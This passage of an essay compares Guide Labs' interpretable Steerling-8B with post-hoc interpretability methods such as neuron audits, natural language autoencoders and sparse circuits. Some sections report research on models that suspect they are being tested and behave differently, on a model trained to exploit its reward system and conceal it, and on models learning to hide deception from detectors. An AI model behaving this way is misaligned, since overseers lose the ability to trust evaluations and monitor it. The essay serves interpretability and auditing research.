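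*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and reduced the quality score by 16%. Nguyen attributes the predictable effects of steering to the linear path from concepts to logits. But in Madsen and colleagues' method, the vector enters at earlier layers and the signal passes through nonlinear computation before it reaches the bottleneck, so the exact sum does not predict the result. The design's contribution is a ready-made vector for each concept, which researchers would otherwise have to extract from a trained model.

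### Which training texts an output resembles

Guide Labs has described its third kind of attribution in conflicting ways. In February 2026 it wrote that Steerling-8B traces its outputs to the training data that "drove the output", and in March it referred to the documents that "shaped" the outputs. In the June technical report, it claims only that the training data and the outputs are similar.

The method supports only the weaker claim. To show that a document influenced an output, researchers would have to estimate what the model would have written without it. Steerling-8B's retrieval system instead averages the hidden states for a passage of output and looks for similar passages among the 11 billion in the training corpus. For example, for a sentence about proving by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational, it returned texts including one on disproof by counterexample. The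 topic is related, but the match doesn't show that the model learned the proof from that text.

The search measures similarity using another model's representation of text. That model, which is smaller and specialises in comparing texts, produced the index of training passages. A small network translates Steerling-8B's averaged hidden states into the other model's format, and is trained to reproduce the vector that model would assign to the same passage. If the translation were perfect, the search would return exactly what the other model would return by itself, whether the passage was written by Steerling-8B, another language model or a person. Madsen and colleagues say that retrieval is meaningful when the similarity reflects the model's own representation. Their definition ensures this by using the same encoder for prediction and retrieval, but the system they built does not meet that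 condition.

Retrieval can still reveal that an output nearly copies a copyrighted text, or that the corpus contains instructions for making weapons. But removing the matching documents might not change what the model writes.

### What the design costs

Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without concepts, to find out whether interpretability makes a model worse. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss. They report that the models with concepts had a slightly higher loss, and that the gap stayed constant as compute increased.

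The fitted lines are not quite parallel. Loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.060 for left-to-right models without concepts and −0.070 for those with them. For diffusion models, the exponents are −0.053 and −0.072. The slopes are probably steeper with concepts because, as Madsen and colleagues explain, the concept layer hurts the performance of the smallest models. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. If the fitted trends did continue, models with concepts would eventually overtake the others. The results are encouraging because they show no sign of a growing penalty, but they do not establish that the gap is constant.

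The compute budgets also cover a narrow range, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest budget. One of the fitted curves still predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against a measured 2.72.

The interpretability scores also improved with compute, though less regularly. Compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation in these scores among the smaller models. Steerling-8B fell slightly short of the forecasts for concept contribution (0.876 against 0.915) and for the match between vectors and names (3.77 against 3.87). For the independence loss, where lower is better, the forecast from compute alone was too high, and the forecast from model size and training tokens was too low by a factor of about 2.5.

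Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with other organisations' models, using the average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They do not report a matching 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without concepts.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
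| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B beats two models that used about twice its compute and trails the average of all six by about 6 points. The closest comparison is with LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model and scores 10 points higher with about twice the compute. Much of that gap comes from mathematics and from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The concept layer may not be responsible, because Madsen and colleagues found that their main training run had included too little mathematics and code and had masked too much of the text in its later stages. Without a model trained the same way but with no concept layer, nobody can separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of those mistakes.

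## How mechanistic interpretability researchers respond

Few mechanistic interpretability researchers have responded to Guide Labs by name. The most direct criticism is a short LessWrong post about the launch of Steerling-8B, whose author argues that training a model to look interpretable may backfire. LessWrong is a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Medical researchers have also tested whether steering Steerling-8B's concepts corrects its mistakes. Most of the relevant work addresses only the general claim, by extracting explanations from ordinary models when Adebayo's argument would not lead anyone to expect such explanations.

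### Ordinary networks may already be legible

Adebayo rejects the belief that ordinary training leaves a model's representations "magically modular". Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, defends a similar belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata studies neurons, the small units inside a network that each output a single number. Many researchers had given up on neurons because some responded to unrelated things, such as a famous one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts.

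Cammarata now thinks that he and his colleagues misread the evidence. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much of the early work. He retrained it with architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. This time, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car instead of one. Superposition would predict that they mix unrelated things.

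For language models, he bases his estimates on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output separately, as "poles", because they can respond to different things. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Figures from 2023 were far lower. Anthropic researchers scored the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

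These figures do not show how much clearer networks have become, because the models, the tools and the scoring all changed. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on the weakest activation counted and on what is regarded as a single thing. One neuron, for example, activates most strongly on the Titanic and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that branch out during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". That history explains why the three share a neuron, but someone who sees it activate still has to work out which of them triggered it.

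Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested the idea more systematically on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They call the effect modest, but making up the difference would take roughly 60% more training compute if loss fell with compute as it does in Madsen and colleagues' left-to-right models.

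They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which parts of the network caused them and which parts used them. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy test, since random text will rarely be about the right subject. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any simulation could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

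Neurons are part of the network itself, so studying them doesn't require training a separate dictionary, as SAEs do, that might come out differently with another random seed. Cammarata shares Adebayo's doubts about SAEs because people who use them study an approximation of the network and usually ignore the original.

Guide Labs can reply that nothing guarantees neurons will be legible. Legible neurons are a side effect of training for something else, and researchers have to describe them again for every new model. The InceptionV1 result supports part of the company's case, because it shows that design decisions affect how legible a network is. However, engineers made those changes to improve learning and did not need a list of human concepts. The result is also evidence against Adebayo's stronger premise that a network trained without constraints on its organisation has no clean organisation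 to find.

### Imperfect tools already find things that matter

An auditor can use a tool that is sometimes wrong if there is another way to check its findings. The best recent example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the two halves on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because the text was nonsense without this step. Reinforcement learning then raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. The model under study stays frozen throughout training.

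During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language long before it replied. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

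Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model suspected a test without saying so in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% from ordinary conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one of them mentioned an evaluation, so these figures are not direct estimates of how often the model suspects a test. But the measure responded sensibly to experiments, rising when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test and falling or staying level when they made the prompts more realistic.

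In a separate auditing exercise, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. Without seeing the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder discovered the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not those that could search only the pretraining documents, where the motive was easy to find.

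Some of the descriptions are false. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the autoencoder may name a king the text never mentions. Its claims about general themes are more reliable than its claims about specific details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Readers can't check claims about the model's reasoning as they can check claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the half that writes the descriptions a black box, and warn that it might infer things the activation does not contain. Running it also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

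In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argues for accepting this kind of partial understanding. The team's Neel Nanda (2025) also presented the argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team has stopped pursuing near-complete reverse engineering and now judges methods by whether they help with concrete tasks. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it recognised the tests. The rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with that recognition. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better than this simple method.

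In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability because they think large models, like the weather, are too complex to explain part by part. They prefer to study patterns across many neurons, which researchers can also do in ordinary models.

Guide Labs' best reply is that finding a problem once is different from explaining every decision. A lender cannot have a research team verify the reasons for every loan it refuses. Adebayo also complains that reverse engineering has not produced models that people can reliably steer. But a concept list drawn up before training may omit the surprises that auditors look for. For example, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it is not an obvious topic in web text. If Steerling-8B represented that suspicion as a discovered concept, somebody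 would still have to work out what the concept meant.

Researchers outside Guide Labs have tested its claim about steering. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which contained a medical hazard. Steerling-8B caught 51 of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, caught 65, although a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly. The researchers then intervened inside each model to try to correct the missed cases. The Steerling-8B results below cover the 132 hazards in descriptions that a physician wrote for the study.

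| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: suppress hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise hazard-related SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a direction from missed towards caught cases | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Intervening on relevant concepts in Steerling-8B worked no better than intervening on random ones. After the random intervention, the model flagged 31% of the hazards it had originally missed and 38% of those it had caught, so its new answers depended little on its old ones. The most successful method was a post-hoc tool applied to an ordinary model, though it left three-quarters of the errors uncorrected.

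The models differ in other ways too, so this is not a fair comparison of the two designs. The SAE was also poor. Basu and colleagues trained it on only 62,662 activations, and about 1,455 of its features were active at a time, which is hardly sparse. But the study shows that a labelled concept is not automatically a useful control. For example, adjusting a variable that tracks whether a text is about heart attacks may not make the model recommend an ambulance.

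### The "most forbidden technique"

The LessWrong author describes Steerling-8B as a diffusion model with an SAE before the output layer, and objects that Guide Labs trains the SAE's activations to match labelled concepts. The author considers this an obvious case of "The Most Forbidden Technique" and fears that the model could appear interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

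The phrase refers to using an interpretability tool as a training signal. Suppose a detector flags signs of deception in a model's activations, and training penalises the model whenever this happens. The model can avoid the penalty by not deceiving, or by representing deception in a form that the detector misses. If it learns to hide deception this way, the developers still have a deceptive model and have lost their means of noticing.

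LessWrong users have raised the same objection to Goodfire, which wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns. Thomas McGrath describes this plan, which he calls intentional design, in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. In his example, a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate slang and learns both the maths and the slang. A developer could use an SAE to see which features each training example would strengthen, and in principle keep the maths and discard the slang. McGrath agrees that the obvious method, removing the pirate direction from each update, fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech.

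McGrath argues that other methods don't cause this evasion. To reduce hallucinations, Goodfire used a probe's output to reward a model, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of that model. The model being trained could therefore increase its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. McGrath reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. He also proposes using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing, but describes such safeguards as hypothetical until researchers have tested them extensively.

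Guide Labs' concept loss creates different incentives from a deception penalty, because it penalises a concept variable that is too low as well as one that is too high. When a text is about weapons, activating "weapons" lowers the loss, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding the topic. The company's steering doesn't reward hiding either, because it suppresses concepts while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged.

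Every active concept adds to the logits in the final step, so the concern that concepts have no causal effect is also mistaken about that step. But labelled concepts could match their labels and still contribute little. Guide Labs' score cannot rule this out because it combines labelled and discovered concepts. Concept leakage is a related risk, because a variable can carry information beyond its label and still agree with that label.

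Part of the objection holds even if every label is right, because the labels describe what a text is about, not what the model is doing. A "deception" concept trained on such labels should respond to a news story about fraud, but it might not respond when the model misleads a user in a message about something else. If a developer later penalised the model whenever "deception" became active, the original objection would fully apply. Natural language autoencoders have an advantage here as long as developers use them only for auditing, because the audited model never trains against them.

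### What a last-layer explanation leaves out

Even a perfect account of Steerling-8B's concepts would not explain how the earlier layers computed them. Madsen and colleagues describe the concepts as topics, such as gradient descent or state elections. In a long calculation, a concept like "arithmetic" might be active throughout, whether or not the answer was correct.

OpenAI researchers have also changed how models are trained, to try to make the whole computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail. The part that remained, called the circuit for that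 task, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. An early layer has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

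Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. A list of active topics would not have led anyone to this prediction. When tested, the model made the predicted error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

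This level of detail takes a lot of compute and human work. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and finds many more that people can interpret than in ordinary models, but it also covers only small models. Gao and colleagues have also begun to link sparse models to ordinary ones, so that changing a readable component in the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the ordinary one. They tested this on two simple tasks, with partial success on one.

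By comparison, Steerling-8B's concept layer adds little overhead, largely because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It may be enough for a user who wants to know which topics influenced an output, but not for someone trying to find out why a chain of reasoning went wrong.

Cost also affects whether anyone will use such designs in the most capable models. A few months before Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, Google DeepMind's team wrote that it saw no sign of inherently interpretable models becoming cheap enough for that use. Madsen and colleagues forecast that in a model as large as the most capable ones, the concept layer would fall below 1% of parameters and the loss in performance would not grow. The first forecast assumes the same design, but a model that knows more might need a longer list of concepts. The second extrapolates from much smaller training runs. Guide Labs has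 not trained a model that large, and the companies that built the most capable models did not use this design, so anyone examining those models today has to rely on post-hoc tools.
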